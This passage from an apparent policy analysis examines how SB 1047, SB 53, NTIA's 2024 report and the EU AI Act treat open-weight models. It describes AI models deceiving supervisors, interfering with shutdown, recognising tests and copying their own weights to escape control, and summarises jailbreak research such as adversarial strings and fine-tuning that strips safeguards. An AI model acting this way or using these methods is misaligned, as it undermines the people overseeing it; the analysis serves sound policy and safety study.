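Wiener stated his threat model explicitly. He wrote that the bill focused on severe and tangible dangers, such as models that help people create new pathogens or shut down the electric grid, and not on "Terminator" risks, whatever people thought of them. In June, the Assembly committee had instead opened its analysis of the bill with a letter from current and former AI company employees, who warned that people could lose control of autonomous AI systems and that humanity might die out as a result. The committee then recommended the amended bill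 as a strong framework for dealing with that danger.

So Lofgren had some basis for her impression that the bill was about existential risk, even though Wiener, its author, rejected it. Wiener defended the bill as a measure against misuse, while the committee had recommended it at least partly as protection against AI systems that escape control. The final text could serve both purposes, which probably helped it win votes but also made it easier for opponents to choose which purpose to attack.

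### Newsom's veto

Newsom sided with neither account. In his veto message, which does not mention open weights, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of the setting in which they are used, and said that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

These two objections assume different sources of danger. If the danger comes from the setting, the same model might be harmless in a shop's chatbot and dangerous in a power station's control room. The natural remedy is a rule for the power station. Like the deployment rules that Databricks proposed to NTIA, such a rule does little about someone who downloads a model to build a weapon. It also does little about a model that escapes control, because that model would not stay in its approved setting.

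Newsom's point about smaller models fits misuse much better, since a specialised biology model might help an attacker more than a large chatbot would. But it is a reason to regulate more models, and many small models are open-weight, so a law that followed it could have burdened open release more than SB 1047 did. A law based only on the settings where models are used would have burdened open release less, because it would have placed most duties on a model's users.

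Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he refused to accept a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Lofgren welcomed the veto on similar grounds. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she called for rules based on empirical data, preferably at the federal level.

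### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener used them for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September after further amendments. The Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis shows that SB 53 took a very different approach from SB 1047.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by size. It also kept written safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster. But it dropped both the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and the requirement that developers be able to shut models down. The committee proposed only that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control.

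The new bill addressed loss of human control more explicitly than SB 1047 had. It listed evading the control of the developer or user as a dangerous capability, separate from help with weapons and cyberattacks. Developers would have to report a loss of control that caused death, injury or property damage. They would also have to report a model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such deception.

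SB 53 barely addressed modified copies, which had been so contentious in 2024. It did not make the original developer responsible for derivatives made by others, though a developer had to publish a new report when it released a substantially modified version of its own model. Publishing weights still counted as deployment, because the definition included making a model available for others to copy or modify. Under the July text, a company could publish the weights of a model that posed a catastrophic risk if it also published its reasons.

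## Loss of human control in the definitions and in the arguments

The executive order behind NTIA's inquiry listed three ways in which a large AI model might be dangerous. The definition of a dual-use foundation model in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which NTIA reprinted in its glossary, gives these examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
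- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The first two examples are mainly about attackers. The third doesn't specify who does the evading. A person could use a model to hide from the authorities, or a model could deceive the people who run it. NTIA read it in the second sense and added self-replication, in which a model copies itself, as another way to evade control.

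### How NTIA treated the third danger

NTIA's chapter on public safety covers "two discrete public safety risks", the order's first two examples, in about three pages. The third example appears in an endnote to the glossary, where NTIA called it an "as-yet speculative risk".

NTIA gave two reasons for not going further. To cause this kind of harm, an AI system would probably need abilities beyond any known in 2024, and it would need more permissions and resources than people were then giving to AI. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software and the internet, couldn't yet do complex or open-ended work by themselves. NTIA cited an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that agents had done well in Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real use.

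The endnote still contains the start of an argument against open release. NTIA pointed out that people who download a model can remove its safeguards, give it more permissions and use it in settings its developer never intended. They may do so without malice; a small firm might connect a downloaded model to its email and bank account to save staff time.

The rest of the report mentions the subject only in passing, and those passages don't all concern the same source of harm.

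| Part of NTIA's report | What NTIA wrote | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits for safety research | Malicious people could misuse models and make effective human control harder | Malicious people |
| Summary of risks and benefits | Do open weights help safety research more than they add misuse or control risks? | Not stated |
| Advice on research | Researchers should study "risks of human deception", among other things | Not stated |
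| Advice on warning signs | The government could track agents' ability to manipulate the outside world | Not stated |
| Endnote on free speech | Restrictions based on a model's proven ability to evade control would face fewer legal challenges | The model |
| Appendix | A worked example about someone who builds a weapon with a model's help | A malicious person |

NTIA cited *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, for the first passage in the table. They found that safety training can fail to remove deceptive behaviour from a language model. They had planted the behaviour deliberately, so the result supports a worry about people who plant hidden behaviour in models. It also supports a worry about deception that arises by accident, because developers might be unable to train it away.

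Some commenters had argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. NTIA replied in an endnote that government restrictions would be easier to defend if they were based on what models do. Its example was evading human control, the danger it had discussed least.

Lack of evidence does not fully explain why NTIA gave this danger so little space. NTIA also believed that no existing model gave people more help with weapons than the internet did, yet it discussed weapons at length, probably in part because it had experiments on them to cite. The consultation may have mattered too, since NTIA based its report largely on public feedback and had asked no questions about models that evade control. In its chapter on societal risks, NTIA adopted a definition of marginal risk that covers only "intentional misuse", but it didn't apply this strictly, since the same chapter discusses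 false information that models produce by mistake.

### MIRI's comment

Loss of control over powerful autonomous systems is the main subject of *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans. MIRI said at the start that it would also discuss harm from malicious or incautious people.

MIRI thought existing models weren't capable enough to pose this risk. It thought the main catastrophic danger from those models was that malicious people would use them for help with weapons, cyberattacks or propaganda. It worried about losing control of future models, possibly arriving quite soon, that might be safe to run only with strict precautions.

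MIRI used the example of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor or secure it. A large developer might eventually learn to prevent this. But if the developer published the weights, smaller or less security-conscious organisations could run the same model, and they would be less able or willing to take the necessary precautions.

MIRI wanted separate tests for misuse and for autonomous harm. To test for misuse, an evaluator can use every available technique to improve the model and try to get dangerous help from it. If a skilled evaluator fails, that is fairly good evidence of safety, at least until someone finds a better technique. In tests for autonomous harm, a model might also recognise the test and behave differently. MIRI's early example was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which had remarked during a routine test that someone seemed to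 have planted an odd sentence to check whether it was paying attention.

Researchers might get around this problem by examining a model's internals to confirm that it lacks the mechanisms for certain behaviour, such as finding security flaws. MIRI wrote that nobody could yet do this reliably. Even if researchers could, someone who downloaded the model might add the missing ability through fine-tuning.

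MIRI concluded that developers should publish weights only if they are confident that doing so will not cause significant harm. NTIA reversed the burden of proof and wanted evidence of danger before it would recommend restrictions. MIRI's standard has a serious difficulty, because MIRI also believed that nobody could determine the full limits of a model's abilities. A developer who applied the standard strictly might therefore never be confident enough to publish a powerful model. MIRI was willing to regard the models of 2024 as safe from loss of control because they were plainly too weak, but it offered no test for when that would stop being true.

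MIRI also considered the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which match a model's security measures to how dangerous the model is. It thought these policies involved a lot of guesswork. But it noted that publishing a model's weights removes most of the security measures, so a company that followed its own policy would have to keep the weights of a sufficiently powerful model private.

Two of MIRI's estimates were about how much time was left. In what it called a naive calculation, MIRI compared GPT-3.5 with the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B and projected that open models would match the closed models of March 2024 by early 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B probably did so in July 2024. MIRI also estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in March 2024 would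 take 6 × 10^24 in December 2026, below even the EU's threshold. MIRI therefore wanted regulators to be able to lower their thresholds quickly.

### Other commenters on AI safety

NTIA's report doesn't cite MIRI. It quotes several other commenters who worried about advanced AI, but mostly on other subjects. It quotes the Future of Life Institute on degrees of openness, the Center for AI Policy on how far open models trail closed ones, and the Transformative Futures Institute on using APIs to block misuse.

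Among the passages NTIA quoted, Anthony Barrett's came closest to MIRI's distinction. Barrett wanted developers to release models in stages, and to publish the weights only when they were confident about managing both "safety risks" and "risks of misuse and abuse". This wording suggests that some risks don't involve misuse, but it doesn't mention a model escaping human control. Microsoft mentioned the exfiltration of an advanced model, but meant theft by a foreign government. These short quotations are poor evidence of what the full comments said, so more commenters may have made MIRI's distinction than NTIA's endnotes suggest.

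### Why the care of the operator matters

An argument for or against releasing a model's weights that is based on loss of control depends on who runs the model. If a model could escape or do serious damage by itself, the outcome would depend partly on the precautions around it, such as how closely people watch it and what they allow it to do. The developer of a closed model chooses those precautions, but once a developer publishes the weights, everyone who runs the model chooses their own.

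Suppose a future model has a tendency to escape, and 200 organisations download and run it. Of these, 190 are as careful as the developer, and each has a 0.1% chance of losing control of it in a year. The other ten are careless, and each has a 5% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one escape in a year is:

- with the developer alone: 0.1%
- with the 190 careful organisations: 1 − 0.999^190 ≈ 17%
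- with the ten careless ones: 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%
- with all 200: 1 − 0.999^190 × 0.95^10 ≈ 50%

In this invented example, the ten careless organisations contribute more risk than the 190 careful ones, so average carefulness is a poor guide to the total risk.

The calculation assumes that the model has the tendency. If the chance of that is only 1%, the risk from publication falls to about 0.5% and the risk from the developer alone to 0.001%. Publication still makes an escape about 500 times as likely, but someone who thinks the tendency very unlikely could reasonably accept the extra risk for the benefits of release.

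The comparison may also understate the closed developer's risk. A large AI company runs far more copies of its model than most downloaders would, and its customers connect those copies to their own files and accounts. Its chance of losing control could be well above that of a single careful organisation. With open weights, the most capable models need data-centre hardware, which keeps many careless people from running them but does less to stop a careless company with money.

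Publication could also make an escape harder to reverse. If a closed model copied itself to a rented server, investigators might find the copy and delete it. An escaped open-weight model, or anyone helping it, could download the weights again.

Keeping the weights private does not make a dangerous model safe, because the model could escape from its developer's computers, perhaps before the public had heard of it. MIRI asked for government monitoring and audits of developers because competition might lead them to neglect safety. It also argued that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on the public without its consent. Someone with this threat model can therefore oppose a closed release as well as an open one.

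Open weights could also reduce the danger by helping researchers study misalignment, in which an AI system's behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended. Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it to see which behaviours persist. OpenAI told NTIA that open releases had helped academics do such research. NTIA expected open models to help with future alignment problems, but warned that some developers might use them without regard for safety and start a race to the bottom.

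MIRI counted this research as an important reason to make existing models more open. For stronger future models, it preferred to give researchers limited access to the internals without letting the weights spread. So the same concern can be a reason to publish a weak model and to withhold a strong one. But what researchers learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones, which matter most for this threat.

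### OpenAI's comment

OpenAI told NTIA that it assessed catastrophic risks under its Preparedness Framework, which covered cybersecurity, autonomous operation, personalised persuasion and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under the framework, OpenAI would not train a model it rated "Critical" unless it could reduce the risk, so the company accepted that a model could be too dangerous before anyone outside the company had access to it.

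OpenAI stopped discussing autonomous operation when it turned to open weights. Its advice on testing modified models, its call for a more resilient society and its example of the state-linked hackers were all about malicious users.

OpenAI's more general advice, to check very expensive models for catastrophic risks, covered loss of control in principle. But a test designed around malicious changes could miss a well-meant change that makes a model harder to supervise. For example, a company might fine-tune a model to work for days without asking for approval because its customers find the questions annoying.

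The remedies also overlap only partly. Stronger defences for power grids would help against both a runaway system and human attackers, but they wouldn't help a company detect that its own agent had started to deceive it. When OpenAI prepared to publish gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its worst-case tests again concentrated on biology and hacking, the first two of the executive order's examples.

### A speculative danger and later evidence

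An obvious objection to MIRI's position in 2024 was that nobody had shown a model capable of escaping human control, a point NTIA made in its endnote. OpenAI wrote that there was not yet enough evidence either to rule out catastrophic risks or to be certain that they were imminent. MIRI largely agreed about the models of the time, and the disagreement was about whether to set rules for future models before there was such evidence.

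There was a good case for waiting, since a rule written in 2024 might have targeted the wrong abilities. But waiting is riskier when a model might hide the relevant behaviour during tests. NTIA advised the government to keep a portfolio of possible risks, including unlikely ones, and to choose warning signs and responses for each. NTIA could have included loss of control in that portfolio without recommending any immediate restriction.

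NTIA's two reasons for setting the danger aside are weaker now than when it gave them. As of late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and many people give them access to files, accounts and the internet. In tests during 2025 and 2026, leading models sometimes deceived the people supervising them, interfered with attempts to shut them down, or behaved better when they seemed to recognise a test. These results make it difficult to call the danger purely speculative, but researchers designed most of the tests to provoke bad behaviour in artificial situations, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

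MIRI had also suggested that self-exfiltration might require strong skills in coding and in finding security flaws. Models with such skills are now available to download, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Developers can no longer rely on open-weight models being too weak at hacking to escape, although GLM-5.3 would not necessarily try to.

Some lawmakers have addressed loss of human control directly. SB 1047 had a clause on models that act with limited human oversight, its successor SB 53 lists evasion of control as a separate danger, and a recital to the EU AI Act mentions unintended problems of control. The American definition that named the danger was in Executive Order 14110. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a new order rescinded it on 20 January 2025, before most of the later evidence appeared.

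The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) replaced the old category with "covered frontier models" and set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to them. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting officials who mostly work on cybersecurity and defence. The Congressional Research Service says the order treats advanced AI systems as potential "dual-use tools", a phrase that fits misuse more easily than loss of control.

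## Outside scrutiny as a safety measure

Many of the people who urged NTIA not to restrict open weights argued that publishing a model makes it safer. The argument has four steps:

1. A developer's own staff miss some of their model's flaws.
2. If the weights are public, many more people can examine the model.
3. Some of these people find flaws that the developer missed.
4. Developers and users act on the findings, so models become safer.

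In this argument, the danger is a defect that nobody has noticed, or that a developer has noticed but not disclosed. For example, a bank might use a model that gives lower scores to loan applicants who write in a certain dialect, even though nobody involved intends any harm.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguished this danger from misuse in a comment that NTIA quotes in an endnote. CISA described "at least two classes of potential harms", one of which covers effects that a model's deployers do not want, such as a security hole in a model that a power company uses. NTIA thought such harms were easier to prevent than harms the deployer intends.

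### What developers miss

Hugging Face gave NTIA several reasons to distrust a developer's own tests. A company about to launch a product has different priorities from the people the product will affect, and it may play down a model's limits without meaning to. Hugging Face also listed common faults in published results, such as test questions leaking into the training data and companies testing a different version from the one they sold.

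Meta's main argument was that open developers can "crowd-source" the search for weaknesses, while closed developers have to rely on in-house experts, so flaws in closed models may stay undetected and exploitable for a long time. Meta used the phrase "illusion of security" partly for this problem and partly for the risk of theft. Meta's best example of useful outside scrutiny was BlenderBot 2, one of its early chatbots. Outside researchers found ways to trick it into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant.

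Meta overstated the contrast, because outsiders find flaws in closed models too. In April 2025, for instance, ordinary users noticed excessive flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o without having its weights.

Other commenters emphasised who else could examine open models. According to the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit EleutherAI, which trains open models, wanted the people closest to a model's use to be able to study its internal behaviour and check its training data for signs that it was unsafe for their purpose. A developer can't anticipate every purpose. In a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), 23 organisations and 24 academics wrote that open models help regulators check compliance with civil rights law and help journalists investigate how AI affects different groups. MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation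 whose safety group includes open and closed developers, wanted auditors and regulators to be able to help design safety tests.

The record of safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning gives some support to the first three steps. Casper and colleagues found that other teams usually broke these safeguards more easily than their inventors had reported, and those teams needed the weights to do it.

### Which inspections need the weights

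The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) described to NTIA in detail what auditors can do with different kinds of access. Drawing on a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others, CDT (2024) distinguished "black-box" audits, in which auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, from "white-box" audits, in which they can also examine its internal workings. Auditors can learn other things from records of how the developer built the model.

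| Inspection | Access it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Look for harmful or biased answers | An ordinary API | Researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating requests into languages such as Zulu |
| Check whether retraining removes safeguards | A fine-tuning service or the weights | Fewer than 100 harmful examples largely undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 |
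| Compare the probabilities of many possible next words | An API that returns all of them, or the weights | A study of bias against African American English |
| Calculate which inputs will make the model fail | The weights, or equivalent tools on the developer's machines | Researchers used an open model to find attacks that they could try on GPT-4 |
| Measure energy use | A model running on hardware the researcher controls | Hugging Face cited a study of the energy that AI models use |
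| Find illegal material that a model learned from | The training data | A researcher found child sexual abuse images in a public dataset |

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues compared how language models responded to African American English and standard American English, in a study that shows both the uses and the limits of API access. GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for a defendant whose statement was in African American English. Larger models showed more of this hidden bias, and training on human feedback sometimes taught models to conceal open racism without removing the hidden bias.

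The researchers got the death-sentence result without GPT-4's weights. But they couldn't run all their tests on GPT-4, because they needed probabilities for a long list of adjectives and OpenAI's API gave them for only the five likeliest next words. OpenAI could have solved this by returning more probabilities, without publishing anything. Companies have a reason to limit them, since people can sometimes use an API to reconstruct part of the model behind it. Hugging Face noted that researchers had developed one such attack on Llama 2, and counted this as another benefit of open weights because defenders learned of the weakness early.

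CDT sometimes overstated the benefits of open weights. It wrote that research on how easily fine-tuning undoes safeguards would have been impossible without open models. But Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, whose study it cited, had also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and found that even harmless training data made the model more likely to give harmful answers. Using an open model as well probably made the work cheaper and easier to control, which is a real but smaller advantage.

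Some work does need white-box access. A researcher who has the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output, and use the result to search for failures systematically instead of guessing which inputs to try. CDT pointed out that small differences in wording can produce very different answers, and that some large models combine several specialised parts, so a black-box auditor might test one part thoroughly and never notice another.

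Weights are less useful for finding out what a model was trained on. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory was able to find the abuse images in LAION, a dataset used to train image generators, because the dataset was public. His discovery depended on open data, not open weights, though CDT presented it as a benefit of openness. Meta told NTIA that it does not publish its training data alongside its weights and, citing privacy, opposed any rule that would give third parties unrestricted access to that data. Hugging Face thought that studying datasets was often the most practical way to judge a model's risks and limitations. Most open developers publish only weights, which leaves out much of what auditors want.

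NTIA concluded that access to weights is "insufficient" for more exhaustive testing but "necessary for most useful testing of foundation models". The first claim is clearly right, but the second is hard to reconcile with the studies of GPT-4. NTIA's endnote cites only an earlier NTIA report, quoting a line about the importance of independent audits that does not mention weights. Even if NTIA was right, its claim shows only that auditors should have the weights, not that everyone should.

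### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Suppose a model has a harmful flaw, and its developer has a 60% chance of finding it. If the weights are public, 50 outside researchers also look for it, each with a 2% chance of success. If they all work independently, the chance that someone finds the flaw is

1 − 0.4 × 0.98^50 ≈ 85%

The developer of a closed model can correct the flaw for every user at once, so a typical user has a 60% chance of getting a corrected model. With an open model, there is an 85% chance that a correction exists, but users also have to install it. If 70% of them do, a typical user's chance of having a corrected model is 0.85 × 0.7 ≈ 60%, about the same as with the closed model.

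In this invented example, publication leads people to find many more flaws but makes current users no safer. The benefit comes with the next model, which the developer can train knowing about 85% of such flaws instead of 60%. Meta's evidence fits this pattern. Meta improved BlenderBot 3 because of what people found in BlenderBot 2, and it told NTIA that outside developers had submitted dozens of bug reports and suggestions for Llama 2, which led to changes in the next generation of models.

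The example probably overstates the benefit of open release in one respect, because researchers who use the same published tests tend to find the same flaws. It also assumes that the closed developer fixes every flaw it finds. Hugging Face doubted this because withdrawing a model from a popular product is expensive, and it cited a Microsoft engineer who had gone to the Federal Trade Commission with concerns about the company's image generator. If the closed developer fixed only half the flaws it found, the typical user's chance would fall to 30%. So the case for publication is much stronger if the main problem is that developers don't fix known flaws than if it is that they don't find them.

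People who use open models can also add their own protections without waiting for the developer. NTIA gave the example of a company that turns a general model into a therapy chatbot and adds filters for harmful mental-health content, which the original developer might not have thought of. Hosting platforms can help too. Hugging Face can put a warning on a model's page, direct people to a safer alternative or restrict downloads, but these steps don't change copies that people already have.

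### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open weights often appealed to the history of open-source software. CDT quoted the programmers' saying that with enough eyeballs, "all bugs are shallow". It also cited the US government's long-standing advice that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. CISA wrote in *Open Source Artificial Intelligence* that people had similar debates about open-source software in the 1990s and that AI developers could learn from them.

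CDT acknowledged that the way people fix open-source code doesn't carry over neatly to AI. A programmer who finds a mistake in code can usually read the faulty lines, see what is wrong and propose a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Most safety problems in models are bad behaviour, not coding mistakes. A correction to a model also often suppresses an ability that malicious people want, so they have a reason to keep the old version. A criminal gains nothing from leaving a security hole in their own web browser, but may gain a lot from a model that still answers dangerous questions. CDT concluded that some assumptions about open source might not hold for AI and called for more research. Withers likewise told NTIA that open-weight models share some of the benefits of open-source software, with important differences.

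The record of open-source software is also more mixed than Meta suggested. Meta credited the open-source community with finding and fixing four security flaws: Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown. Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in processor design rather than in open-source code. Anyone could read the code that contained the other two, but Heartbleed went unreported for about two years and Shellshock for about 25.

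Automated tools have since made up for some of this inattention. CDT mentioned OSS-Fuzz, which continuously scans hundreds of open-source projects for weaknesses. Such tools feed a program strange inputs and look for easily recognised signs of failure, such as crashes. A model's failures are harder to define, and NTIA listed the difficulty of describing how models can fail among the obstacles to outside evaluation.

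The comparison does work for the ordinary software around a model. Meta told NTIA that developers can apply a fix to this code universally, while a fix to the weights often has to be tailored to a particular model or may require retraining.

### Access for chosen researchers

If scrutiny is the only goal, a model needs many capable and independent examiners. Most people who download it will never examine it, and some may not be able to. Hugging Face pointed out that public weights are of little use to someone without the necessary skills or computing power. It wanted a broad range of people to have access, especially organisations with no ties to the developer, and suggested that an independent body could give access to researchers with specific, well-justified projects.

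Seger and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2023 as an alternative to publishing the most capable models. Meta agreed with their paper that safety research suffers from too little access to advanced models, but quoted it to argue for publication.

The risk of giving researchers access to a model depends on how they get it. Meta released the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and its weights appeared online about a week later. Giving researchers copies can therefore lead to unintended publication. It is safer to keep the model on the developer's computers and let researchers study its internals and fine-tune it there.

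That method leaves the developer in charge, which was CDT's main objection to relying on closed models. In March 2024, more than 300 researchers signed an open letter complaining that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts and changed terms of use to deter some kinds of evaluation. CDT warned that researchers who fear losing access or being sued may avoid looking for harms the developer has overlooked. The letter's title called for a "safe harbor", or protection for researchers who test models in good faith. A promise of such protection would help, particularly if someone other than the developer decided who qualified.

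Results obtained through an API can also be hard to reproduce. A company can replace the model behind its API at any time, and Hugging Face noted that some companies also rewrite users' prompts without giving full details. As a result, researchers may not know which system they tested. A downloaded model stays the same, which is why GitHub (2024) told NTIA that direct access to weights allows peer review and reproducible research. An access scheme could address this by keeping old versions available for as long as people need to check results.

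The cheap, informal experiments that open weights allow would be harder to replace. Hugging Face developed its tests for bias in image generators on models it could run itself, then applied them to commercial systems. It argued that evaluators need open models "substantially similar" to commercial ones to develop such tests. The best open models are now only months behind closed ones, so evaluators mostly have what they need. Publishing one more model of the same strength therefore adds less to outside scrutiny, though outsiders would still need access to that model to find its own defects.

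### One experiment and two threat models

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models, including Vicuna, a modified version of Llama, to calculate odd strings of text that made the models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Some of the strings also worked on closed models. Several participants in NTIA's inquiry cited this experiment, but not for the same purpose:

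- CDT cited it to show that open models help researchers audit closed ones.
- Hugging Face cited it as a reason to study the limits of safety techniques.
- Meta cited it as evidence that closed models are not necessarily safer.
- NTIA listed it among the safety research that open weights make possible.

Elsewhere in its report, NTIA warned that attackers could use open models to exploit weaknesses in other AI systems. The same experiment supports that warning. Researchers found a flaw that developers can now work on, which is what someone worried about hidden defects will notice. Someone worried about misuse will notice that published weights helped people break into closed models. Both are right about what happened, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger.

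The two concerns can get confused, as Meta's reply to NTIA shows. One of NTIA's main questions was how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed ones. Meta answered that responsible open release reduces risk overall, because a wide community can quickly identify vulnerabilities and poor outcomes. This is a reasonable answer about defects, but it doesn't help much with a model that gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen. That model is working as its user intends, and it would be no safer to publish if outside researchers confirmed that the instructions were accurate.

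Evidence about misuse is equally unhelpful to someone worried about defects. OpenAI's account of cutting off state-linked hackers shows that a closed developer can act against people it catches, but it gives no reason to think that OpenAI would have noticed how GPT-4 treated defendants who spoke African American English. A laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no help with biology would remove one reason to keep weights private, but it would not change the need for outside testing.

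Some supporters of openness did address both concerns. The joint letter's signatories wrote that they were not claiming openness was always beneficial, and accepted that it might make some risks worse. CDT answered the misuse argument by pointing out that people often get past the safeguards on closed models too, but conceded that closed developers can respond when this happens. Microsoft changed its filters after people used its image generator to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift. ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software, blocked the user who had made robocalls in Joe Biden's voice, but the publisher of an open model could not have taken either step.

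## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's legislators accepted a modest version of the argument that openness can replace other safeguards. Under the AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model under an open-source licence has to provide less documentation, because publication already reveals some of what the documentation would contain. This exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

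### What the exemption removes

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to firms that build products on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The open-source exemption removes the first two duties. Article 54 also excuses open-source providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

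| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
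| Protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The last two duties don't apply to closed models without systemic risk either, so the exemption is worth only the first three rows.

To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption matters only within a certain range of training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 operations as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose, and the exemption normally stops at 10^25. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, well within that range.

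The Act has a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, the finished products people build from models. The exemption doesn't cover high-risk or prohibited systems, or those that interact directly with people or show them AI-generated content. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, concludes that this exemption has little practical effect.

### Transparency as the reason

The legislators explained their reasons in recitals, numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and help courts interpret them. In recital 102 of the final text, published by the Council of the European Union, they first wrote that open-source software and models can contribute to research and innovation and provide "significant growth opportunities" for the EU economy. They then wrote that an open-source model should count as highly transparent if its provider publishes the weights, the architecture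 and information about its use.

This is a weaker claim than the one Meta and others had made to NTIA, that outsiders find flaws and so make models safer. Recitals 102 to 104 don't contain that argument. According to recital 101, firms that build on a model need to understand it well, both to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties. The legislators seem to have thought that a firm that has downloaded the weights needs less help from the developer because it can test the model itself.

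Publishing the weights is only a partial substitute for documentation. Someone who downloads a model can count its weights and find its maximum input length, but can't reliably work out how the developer collected and filtered the training data or why it made particular design choices. They can run their own tests, but may never learn what the developer's tests found. The exemption removes Article 53's requirement to document the training process and the results of evaluations.

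The legislators noticed part of this gap. *Recital 104* of the Act says that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a data summary. The same reasoning would have justified keeping the duty to document training and testing, but the legislators did not extend it that far.

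Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for openness, objected to the exemption for this reason. In its *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Paul Keller warned that the exemption could allow open-source models to be less well documented than closed ones. A company could avoid even basic transparency by choosing an open licence and ignoring its spirit. Keller thought well-run open-source projects should be documenting their models anyway, and wanted the exemption to cover only AI systems.

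The Act already excludes people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes, and recital 109 calls for simpler compliance for small companies. These provisions address an objection a small developer might raise, that even simple documentation is a burden when a regulator can ask for it. The exemption therefore mostly helps professional developers, many of whom probably have the resources to write the documents.

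### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Under recital 104, transparency and an open-source licence are not a "sufficient reason" to excuse providers of more powerful models from their duties. The recital gives no reason for this, but the ones that follow contain several of the concerns that people had raised with NTIA.

Recital 110 of the AI Act calls for attention to both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in the same sentence. It also lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination, disinformation and major accidents. This list is much longer than the three examples in the American executive order, and it makes it clearer that a model could cause harm without a malicious user.

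Recital 110 also lists how a provider releases a model, and whether people can remove its guardrails, among the factors that affect systemic risk. For example, someone could download a model and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests.

The concern about recall is in recitals 111 and 112, where the legislators wrote that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it reaches the market. CNAS gave NTIA the same reason for caution about weights that nobody can withdraw. A November 2023 draft of the Act included this uncertainty in its definition of a model with systemic risk, whose outputs "may not be known and understood at the moment of its development and release".

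The Act responds to this by requiring early notice. A provider must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that its model will reach it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they usually know before training ends whether a model will reach the threshold. The legislators thought early notice especially important for planned open-source releases, because it may be harder to make a provider comply after release. However, a provider that has met its duties doesn't need the AI Office's permission to publish.

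Misuse, control and recall help explain why the exemption is limited, but the Act treats them as reasons to test a model and reduce its risks, not to keep its weights private. It also doesn't set a lower threshold for open models, although recital 111 would allow thresholds to reflect how a provider releases a model.

### Where the line falls

Besides the presumption above 10^25 operations, European Commission's *Article 51* lets the Commission designate a less expensive model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

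Two well-known open-weight models show how rough the presumption is. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

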